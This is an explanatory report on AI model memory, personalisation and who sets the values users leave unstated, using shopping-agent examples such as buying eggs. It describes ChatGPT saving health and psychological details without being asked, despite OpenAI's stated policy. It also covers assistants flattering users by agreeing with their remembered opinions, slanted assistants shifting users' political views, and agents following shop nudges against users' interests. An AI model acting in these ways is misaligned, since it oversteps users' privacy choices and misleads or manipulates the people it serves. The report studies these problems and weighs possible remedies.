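An assistant first has to choose what to keep. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the model wrote short notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, reports that a background process has also drawn on past chats since April 2025, and that a more capable version now combines details from many conversations without being asked. Claude used to summarise chats after they ended. Since August 2026 it has saved details during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide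 what's in it*.

ChatGPT's original notes are a list of separate items. The newer system keeps a broader summary and updates it over time, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Claude stores what it keeps in short files organized by topic, and each project has its own memory.

When the user makes a new request, the system has to select which stored text the model will see. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The program around the model can search memory before every turn and add whatever looks relevant, or the model can run a search itself when one seems useful. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT looks for personal details only when they are likely to improve the reply. ChatGPT can also use those details to word a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference when someone wants a restaurant.

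ChatGPT users can see only part of what it remembers about them. The memory summary may omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's settings list everything Claude remembers, organized by topic, and users can read, edit or delete each entry.

By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Users can turn on a separate setting to allow this, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. The default protects privacy but leaves out much of what would reveal a person's values. Someone who avoids certain investments for religious reasons has to explain this in each new conversation, write it into their custom instructions or turn on the setting.

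### Where memory is on by default

Memory is now on by default in most of the main assistants, with exceptions for some regions and workplaces:

- **Claude:** Memory is on for free users and for individual subscribers. As recently as October 2025, subscribers had to turn it on themselves, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) reported. It also starts on in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while members of older ones have to opt in.
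- **ChatGPT:** Popular Science describes memory as on by default. BGR reported in 2025 that the EU was an exception, but OpenAI's current help page doesn't state the default, so this may have changed. The newer form of memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated business workspaces.
- **Gemini:** Google announced that the use of past chats would be on by default when it introduced the feature in Canada. For users in the EU and UK, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives consent as the legal basis for memory. European law doesn't accept a preselected setting as consent, so people there should have to agree first.
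- **Microsoft 365 Copilot:** Microsoft said that memory in this workplace assistant would be on by default from July 2025, with controls for both users and administrators.

People tend to keep default settings, so the number who have memory on is poor evidence of how many want it. They are especially likely to overlook this setting because memory works in the background.

### Who writes the entries

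Two studies of donated ChatGPT histories examined what prompted each memory entry. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the US, who obtained their data under European privacy law and gave it to the researchers. ChatGPT had made 2,050 entries about 65 of them. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found requests for 84 entries (4%), made by only 25 people. ChatGPT made the other 96% without a detected request.

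The result is close to that of *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, from September 2026, in which ChatGPT made 95.36% of updates without a command. The logs in that study came from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers searched them for commands in several languages, including Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to catch typing errors. The two samples are very different, so neither result is likely to be peculiar to one group of users.

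Both studies depend on word lists, however, which miss requests such as "From now on, use metric units" and match sentences that aren't requests, such as "I can't remember the hotel's name." These errors are unlikely to change the overall picture. For users to have requested even half of the entries in the study by Dash and colleagues, the search would have had to miss more than 900 requests.

The results also fit poorly with OpenAI's description of saved memories. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, though OpenAI's newer help page adds that ChatGPT may save useful context by itself. Both studies count only the notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, and participants donated their histories before the June 2026 update. The share of memories saved at users' request has probably fallen since then,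 because the new background process doesn't need a request.

A user may welcome an entry they didn't ask for. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while looking for a recipe would probably be glad not to have to repeat it. The 96% therefore measures who starts an entry, not how many entries are unwanted, which would require asking the users. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, so about one in six went further.

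Dash and colleagues classed 52% of memory entries as containing psychological information, such as one recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The memories of 35% of participants contained health information, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive details unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human readers about personal data only 74% of the time.

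Entries can also outlast the situation that produced them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that ChatGPT's memory tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. A few bad nights before an exam could become a record of insomnia, which would then affect later advice on work or travel.

Dash and colleagues propose warning people earlier. Their tool predicts when a message is likely to lead to a sensitive entry and suggests another wording. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages kept the sensitive detail from being linked to the user while preserving what the user wanted to know. But the user has to stop and read a warning, which brings back some of the elicitation burden that memory removes.

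### Asking an assistant to forget

Information enters memory without effort from the user, but removing it can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the fact entirely to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any file that contains it, and to disconnect any app that contains it. Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns memory back on. With Claude, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memory entries that came from it, so the user has to remove those separately or reset the whole memory.

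Telling the assistant "forget that" would be easier. Goel and colleagues tested how well this works in research systems and in tools that developers use to build assistants. In each of 100 scenarios, a user revealed a chain of related facts over several sessions, then asked the assistant to delete one fact and change another. An assistant got credit only if it had the fact in memory beforehand, so it couldn't pass by never having stored it. They also tested how fully and accurately each assistant could report what it had stored.

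| Memory system | Deletions carried out | Edits carried out | Score for reporting what it stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilaMem, the researchers' prototype | 47% | 3.05% | 82.58% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.66% | 65.90% |
| HippoRAG | 0% | 3.66% | 81.61% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.44% | 80.66% |
| Full text of recent conversations | 0% | 0.61% | 84.00% |

The edits were a hard test because other facts depended on the one that changed. If a user moves to a new office, for example, their commute changes too. The assistant had to give only the new answer about the commute.

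Some of the systems scored zero because of how the researchers connected them. Mem0 can delete an entry by its ID, but the test didn't give it access to that function. HippoRAG deletes only text that matches exactly, so an everyday request doesn't work. MilaMem's 47% overstates how much it erased, because it hides entries from its search but keeps them in a separate log. The results can't be applied directly to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which have their own memory systems and let users delete entries from a menu. But they suggest it's worth checking the menu after asking an assistant in conversation to forget something.

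A user can also state preferences about memory itself, by telling the assistant in advance what it may keep. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information" and had a language model screen each new entry. Screening cut the maximum share of prohibited facts that MilaMem could recall from 100% to 15.63%, but it also lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep.

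### How far context moves an answer

Stored facts matter only if they change what the assistant does. In the largest comparison, Wang and colleagues had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects from films to credit cards. The researchers also put the questions to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer API, with no information about any user.

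Among the recommended companies, Patagonia fell from 91% without user information to 37% in people's own accounts, much like Tesla's fall from 93% to 35%. Answers from people's own accounts were more varied on all nine questions, by three different measures. One of these was entropy,

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of all recommendations that went to option i. For 100 answers with five options each, H is 1.61 if every answer has the same five options and 6.21 if no option ever appears twice.

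Several things other than accumulated context could have contributed to the gap:

- People used the consumer apps, where the company may add its own instructions or the user's location.
- The survey told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on, and some may have written their custom instructions while taking it.
- The researchers checked 32 working links to conversations and found earlier messages in four of them, although everyone was supposed to start a new chat for each question.
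- Only 800 of the 1,606 people who began the survey finished it. Some left because they didn't want to log in or create an account, so those who stayed may have had fuller accounts than most users.

A second experiment in the same study isolates the effect of context better. The researchers used the developer connection again but put a short invented profile before each question, describing, for example, a mayor who wants to improve public health. The answers tended to vary even more than those from real accounts. Adding strangers' chat histories had less effect. A few sentences about a person can therefore make a model's answer very different from its usual one, although this doesn't prove that memory caused the difference in real accounts. Asking the same question from the same account with memory on and then off would test this more directly.

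Some of the variety was not useful. On one multiple-choice question from a medical exam, the answers from different people's accounts included all four options, only one of which is correct. A user's history should not change the answer to a question like that.

### Defaults that differ from person to person

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the case for inference before today's assistants existed. In *Deciding by Default* (2013), he discusses personalised default rules, which set each person's default using what an institution knows about them, such as their past choices. People get something that suits them, as they would with an active choice, but they don't have to do anything, and they can still overrule the default.

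Memory lets an assistant fill in unstated preferences for almost any request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the standard sights, but with it, the plan favours wildlife photography and quiet dinners, and treats strong air conditioning in the hotel as essential. Few people would think to put all of that in a request or a custom instruction. Memory could help people with unusual tastes the most, because it can supply preferences that an assistant designed around the majority has no reason to ask about.

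The benefits so far are less clear than argued. In Google DeepMind's five-day study, memory made a relationship-advice chatbot seem more personalised but no more useful.

### Objections and replies

People sometimes do things they wouldn't endorse after thinking about them. Someone who always books the cheapest flight may wish they flew less but give in to the low price each time. If the assistant records "prefers cheap flights" and lists those flights first, it makes the habit harder to break. A human assistant might make the same mistake, but could also notice the user's regret.

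One reply is that stated preferences are unreliable too. People may say what sounds admirable, and some form a view only when asked. An assistant's memory also contains what users say about themselves, so it may have evidence of both a habit and the wish to change it. The assistant can then ask, "You've mentioned wanting to fly less. Should I look at trains first?" This works only if the user has expressed the wish. If an assistant has only behaviour to go on, it can't distinguish a habit from a conviction, so it should check with the user before acting on the inference in ways that are expensive or hard to undo.

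Errors are another problem, because the user sees the recommendation but not the inference behind it. Someone whose assistant has wrongly concluded that they dislike museums may never find out why their itineraries contain none. One counterargument is that a common default also leads to unseen errors, for everyone it doesn't suit. With memory, a user can at least open the settings and correct the entry.

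But researchers and journalists can test a common default because it is the same for everyone, and one person's discovery helps all the others. Outsiders can't inspect what an assistant has inferred about a particular user. Wang and colleagues make a related point about safety tests, which developers usually run without giving the model any user information. They want companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic artificial profiles so that the tests come closer to what people experience.

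An assistant that knows little about someone may also fill the gaps with stereotypes. Dash and colleagues found names in the memories stored for 63% of their participants, and a name can suggest a person's sex, ethnicity or religion. Leaving sensitive subjects out of memory doesn't entirely prevent stereotyping, because a model can still guess at them from a name and a neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black and White women and men, but don't report whether the four groups received different recommendations.

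Defenders of inference can answer that a single default is also a stereotype, since it treats everyone as a typical user. As evidence about an individual accumulates, it should also outweigh assumptions about their group. Three bookings at vegetarian restaurants are better evidence of someone's diet than their surname. This answer works well for frequent users but less well for new users and people who reveal little, because the assistant has hardly anything except group assumptions to go on, and theirs are the unstated preferences it most needs to guess.

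Users can also mistake flattery for a good fit. If an assistant remembers their opinions and agrees with them, they may think it understands them. Dash and colleagues warn that continual adaptation to people's beliefs could confine them to a "conversational filter bubble". User ratings won't reliably reveal the problem, because people may rate an answer highly whether it suits them or only pleases them.

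Developers can test for flattery by asking questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who the user is. A vegetarian should get different recipes from other people, but the same account of what a vegetarian diet does for the heart. Wang and colleagues showed that such tests are practical. They put 514 exam questions to GPT-4o mini ten times without context, and then once for each of ten simulated users with borrowed chat histories. On 23% of the questions, at least one simulated user got an answer that hadn't appeared in any of the ten runs without context. The questions didn't justify these changes, though the changes weren't necessarily flattery.

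Assistants' answers to contested moral questions are harder to test, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. An assistant that considers a user's concern for workers' rights when it shops for them is following their values. If it also tells them that their position on a minimum wage law is clearly correct, it may only be telling them what they want to hear.

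## Who sets the values that users leave unstated

Suppose a user in Lyon tells a shopping agent to order the ingredients for pancakes. The shop's website offers a dozen eggs from caged hens for €2.00 and a dozen free-range eggs for €3.50. The user has never mentioned animal welfare, so the agent has to decide whether better conditions for the hens are worth an extra €1.50. Its choice depends on lawmakers, the staff who trained the model, the business that put it in an app, the company that made it the default assistant on a phone, and the shop that built the website.

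### How each party can settle the question

Lawmakers set some limits before an agent chooses anything. The EU banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012 but still allows larger ones, so the law sets a minimum standard whatever the agent buys. EU law also requires a code on eggs that shows how the farmer kept the hens. Without such labels, even an agent instructed to favour animal welfare would have little information to use. China and the US have also made rules about the models themselves, though these don't specify choices such as which eggs to buy. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

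A developer can set these values without anyone having chosen them, because a model picks up attitudes to animals from its training text and from the people who rate its answers. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues found that language models reliably recognised statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemned them. When the models wrote freely, they often excused harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Writing differs from shopping, but the result fits the earlier finding that agents without instructions lean towards frugality and conformity, so such an agent would probably buy the caged eggs.

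The business that deploys the model can give it further instructions. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, but that promise covers only OpenAI's own products. A supermarket that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model could tell it to suggest the supermarket's own brand first. If the own-brand eggs come from caged hens, the supermarket has made a choice about animal welfare for its users while considering only its profit margin.

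Phone and browser makers influence which developer's defaults a person gets. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports a US survey in which 83% of the 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform had tried ChatGPT, compared with 48% for Gemini and 30% for Copilot. Among people who had used an assistant built into a smartphone, the figures were 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 37% for Google Assistant. PYMNTS plausibly attributes the narrower gap to the assistants that phones offer by default, though the survey didn't test this. If Google replaces its Assistant with Gemini on someone's phone, that person gets different defaults without choosing them.

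The shop can sort the eggs by price, preselect a box or label one "best seller". As an earlier section described, such labels frequently led agents to ignore a value the user had stated. An agent has even less reason to resist them when the user has stated no value.

### What users may change

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a developer specification. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and released the current edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The egg purchase is one of those situations.

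In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI divides its guidance into hard rules and defaults. Hard rules are "not overridable by users or developers", and most of them prohibit something, such as helping with a catastrophic weapon. Defaults apply when nobody has specified anything else. The model may adjust its tone or style in response to hints, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks, so that these defaults don't "quietly drift based on vibes". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new edition with the previous one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

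Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. It contains "hard constraints", which no instruction can lift, and "instructable behaviors", which are defaults. A business can adjust the defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them within the limits the business sets. For example, a user can ask for brutally honest feedback or swearing. Claude should be more cautious about requests to loosen a default than to tighten one. A business can't remove some protections for users. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should tell people when it can't help with something so they can look elsewhere.

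Under either document, a user can change the egg default with a sentence like "always buy free-range". It's harder to say what the agent should do before the user thinks of that. The new Model Spec rests on five values: doing what people intend, causing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own decisions, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social norms. These could conflict, since attending to those affected is a reason to buy free-range eggs if hens count among them, but following social norms may be a reason to buy the cheaper box if the norm is whatever most shoppers buy. Anthropic's constitution includes the welfare of non-human beings in a list of considerations for Claude to weigh,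 but it doesn't rank the list.

OpenAI also limits how far a model may guess at a user's deeper values. Mowshowitz quotes its warning that "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision. So if an agent knows that a user follows several animal charities, it could mention the free-range eggs or ask about them. Buying either the free-range or the caged eggs without raising the choice would be harder to defend, because both rely on a guess.

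How a company defines style affects what it leaves to users. Cornelißen reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style depends more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted guidance included much of the material on loving humanity and being curious, which he considers more than style. If he is right, a change meant to give users more say over style also removed some guidance about values.

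None of these documents guarantees what an agent will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition or teach something the company didn't intend, and no training can cover every situation. For an everyday purchase that the documents don't mention, what the model learned in training may affect its choice more than any published principle.

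### Who helps to write the defaults

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and a group from different departments approves the changes. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text. It argues that more intelligent models won't make this work unnecessary, because in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." That is a good reason for people to decide, but not a reason for those people to be OpenAI's employees. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried asking the public.

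Anthropic did so first, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting set of rules, or constitution, overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic used few of the public's rules in Claude itself. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

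In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of an exercise it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked alternative answers to difficult prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI then compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

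Both exercises reached people who would never have written to an AI company, and both led to real changes. But the companies chose the format, interpreted the answers and decided which ones to act on. Agreement with the Spec is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who accept a general principle may disagree about how to apply it. For example, most people would probably agree that an assistant should consider "those affected", but many of them would still disagree about how that applies to the hens.

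### Whether the content of a default matters

It would matter less who wrote developers' defaults if the defaults were neutral or if people ignored them. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. People thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but many Democrats saw one too. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

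The study shows that adding one instruction can change how the public sees a model's politics. Whoever writes that instruction has some influence over every user who doesn't write their own. An accurate answer can still seem slanted to someone who dislikes it, so perceived slant isn't the same as bias.

Other experiments show that slanted assistants can change people's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on several political subjects,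 and warning people about the bias didn't prevent them.

Conversation can have the same effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side even when their own party took the opposite side.

The researchers deliberately slanted these assistants and measured opinions soon afterwards, so the results show what a slanted default could do but don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's or Claude's ordinary defaults. A shopping agent also differs from a writing assistant in that it can apply a value thousands of times without changing the user's mind, because the user may never think about the subject.

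### Agents follow defaults too

An agent encounters defaults that other people have set, such as a preselected box on a shop's website or a donation already filled in at the checkout. If it accepts them, the website's owner decides what the user left unstated.

The first detailed evidence came from models that are now old. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, May 2025) tested eight models on a game that other researchers had already tested on people. Each player chose between baskets of prizes whose contents were mostly hidden, and could spend points to look inside before choosing. In half the games, one basket was marked as the default.

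People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't marked as the default, and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did.

Following the default wasn't a mistake in this game, because the researchers had made the basket with the most prizes the default. The models earned about as much with the default as people did. A shop doesn't have to preselect the best option for the customer.

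Suggestions did the models more harm. When the game recommended a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. Without any suggestion, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, the same as people. With an early suggestion, people still earned 172, but no model earned more than 159. When the game suggested another basket after the models had chosen, they sometimes switched to a worse one.

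A study from October 2026 looked at newer models and asked whether the wording of a default matters. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two games with four players each. In one, every player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which collapses if the group takes too much. In the other, every player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and everyone loses their contribution unless the total reaches 60. The researchers filled in a number in advance and added a sentence about it. They then calculated

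pull = P(number, when filled in) − P(number, with no default)

where P is the probability that the model chooses that number. A pull of 0 means that the default made no difference, and a pull of 1 means that a model which would never have chosen the number now always does.

| Gist of the added sentence | Average pull when taking | Average pull when contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected; you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
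| Pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it; choose your own | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but emphasising that freedom reduced the pull in both games. The effect on a single model could be much larger. With 26 tokens filled in, more than any sensible strategy would take, GPT-5.4 chose 26 with probability 0.27 after the first sentence and 0.88 after the second.

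Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is used, but their own averages don't clearly support that. In the contribution game, the average pull ranged from 0.15 to 0.43 depending on the wording. With the same wording, defaults that differed from a model's usual choice had a pull of 0.00 on Gemma 4 and 0.96 on Llama 3.3. It is safer to conclude that both matter, and that a model that resists one default may accept a slightly different one. A company therefore can't certify an agent as resistant to defaults after testing it with a single prompt.

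The study left out Claude and Gemini because its method required access to the probabilities behind a model's answers. The GPT models also had to answer without reasoning first, and every model made only one choice. An agent that thinks for longer may do better. Neither study gave the model a user's values to follow, so their findings apply most directly to values that users leave unstated.

Whoever designs the page can take advantage of this. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that the wording that encourages free choice weakened generous defaults as well as selfish ones. A shop could therefore write "we suggest" beside the highest-margin eggs and "choose whatever you like" beside a donation to an animal charity.

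### Who has the right to choose

Critics argue that nobody elected AI companies to choose values for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI shares some of this concern. It reasons that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore wants its models to follow users' and businesses' instructions within the hard rules. In one of its examples, the model should help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without making them justify it.

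That works when the user has said what they want, but the person ordering pancake ingredients hasn't. An agent that picks the cheaper eggs is treating the hens' welfare as worth less than €1.50, so that choice isn't neutral. The company has to choose some default, but it can choose one that users will notice and can easily change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts", but because they are published, outsiders can at least object to them.

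Defenders of the companies can reply that elections aren't the only check, because users who dislike an assistant's values can switch to another. Many people try more than one. PYMNTS concludes that most people start with one AI platform and stop there, but its percentages add up to 161%, so at least 31% of the people it surveyed must have used two or more. But people who try a second assistant may not move to it, and those who do may leave behind what the first has learned about them.

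Competition works best on qualities that users can see. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users noticed the missing warmth and protested, but users don't protest about a box of eggs that an agent never mentioned. Switching assistants also achieves little if they all lean the same way, as Westwood and colleagues' results suggest they do on US politics. Consumer groups could help more by running the same shopping list through several agents and publishing what each one bought.

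Others see an advantage in shared defaults. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue that an assistant which adapts fully to each user could reinforce their biases, make them dependent on it and divide society further (*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*, 2024). Under their proposal, governments would set restrictions that nobody can change, companies could add their own requirements, and users could personalise whatever remained open.

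This approach protects people other than the user, who have no say in the user's custom instructions. It also gives companies a reason not to confirm whatever a user already believes. But it doesn't settle how much should be decided at each level. An animal welfare organisation might want a minimum standard for eggs that no user can waive, while a family on a tight budget might consider that an imposition. Kirk and colleagues' argument is strongest where a personal choice would seriously harm others, and weaker for legal products that people reasonably disagree about.

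Skjuve and colleagues raise a different concern, that customisation may give people a false sense of control, or "pseudo-autonomy". Users feel they are shaping the assistant, but the developer still controls what they can change, and users may be unable to tell the effects of their own settings from the assistant's default behaviour. Some of the 169 participants asked the AI to help write its own instructions, which gave it some influence over their attempt to control it. Others recognised the limits of customisation, including one who wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system".

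The researchers didn't measure how the assistants behaved, so pseudo-autonomy is their interpretation of what people wrote. Customisation can still be useful, since a person who adds "always buy free-range" will probably get different eggs. But after choosing the assistant's name, its tone and the kind of eggs it buys, they may assume that everything else it does reflects their values too. They may then check less and miss its choices about packaging, working conditions or the shop's own brand.

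### Remedies, by the effort they ask of users

Four remedies would give users or the public more influence over these choices. They differ mainly in how much each user has to do.

| Remedy | Effort for each user | Who still has influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice at setup | A few minutes, before the first use | Whoever picks and words the questions | Covers few subjects, and many people have no view yet |
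| Value profile from a trusted organisation | One choice, occasionally reviewed | The organisation | Few people may choose one |
| Default set by public deliberation | None for most people | The panel, and the company that interprets its views | One answer for everybody |
| Questions only on high-stakes matters | Seconds, now and then | Whoever decides what counts as high stakes | Misses small choices that add up |

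Requiring users to choose at setup guarantees an answer from everyone, but only to the questions asked. If ten questions about values took half a minute each, a new user would spend five minutes on them before getting any help. They would also have to decide about eggs, flights and working conditions before seeing what those choices cost. The questions would be easier to answer if the assistant asked them later, using the person's own purchases as examples, but the default would apply until then.

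A value profile would be a set of shopping instructions written by an organisation such as an animal charity, a religious body or a consumer association. Users would choose the one they trusted, and they can already do this by pasting such a text into their custom instructions. It suits people who know whose judgement they trust but don't want to research every product. The closest precedent is discouraging, since only about 2% of Vanguard's eligible investors had chosen a voting policy. Shoppers might be more willing to choose, because their choice would change what they receive. They would still depend on the organisation to keep the profile up to date, and two trusted organisations could disagree, for instance if an environmental group preferred a local caged-egg farm to a distant free-range one.

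Public deliberation moves the work from all users to a small panel, whose members can spend hours on a question that nobody would study before ordering groceries. It is the only one of the four remedies that improves the outcome for users who do nothing. But a panel can only choose one default. If 60% of its members prefer the cheaper eggs, users who agree with the other 40% will still have to speak up. The panel's decision also has little force if the company can reject it, as OpenAI and Anthropic could. A company could promise in advance to adopt the panel's answer on certain subjects or publish its reasons for refusing.

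Asking users only about high-stakes matters requires little effort from them, and the questions come when they have a real choice to make. The usual tests for high stakes are price and whether the user can undo the action, and neither would ever flag the choice between caged and free-range eggs. Buying free-range adds €78 a year to the cost of a weekly dozen, but no single order comes near a threshold of €50. An agent could instead add up what a value costs over time. After a month, it might report that caged eggs had saved the user about €6 and ask whether to keep buying them. The user would answer once instead of 52 times a year, but whoever words the question would still have some influence, since some people would answer differently if they read "kept the hens in cages" instead of "saved you €6".
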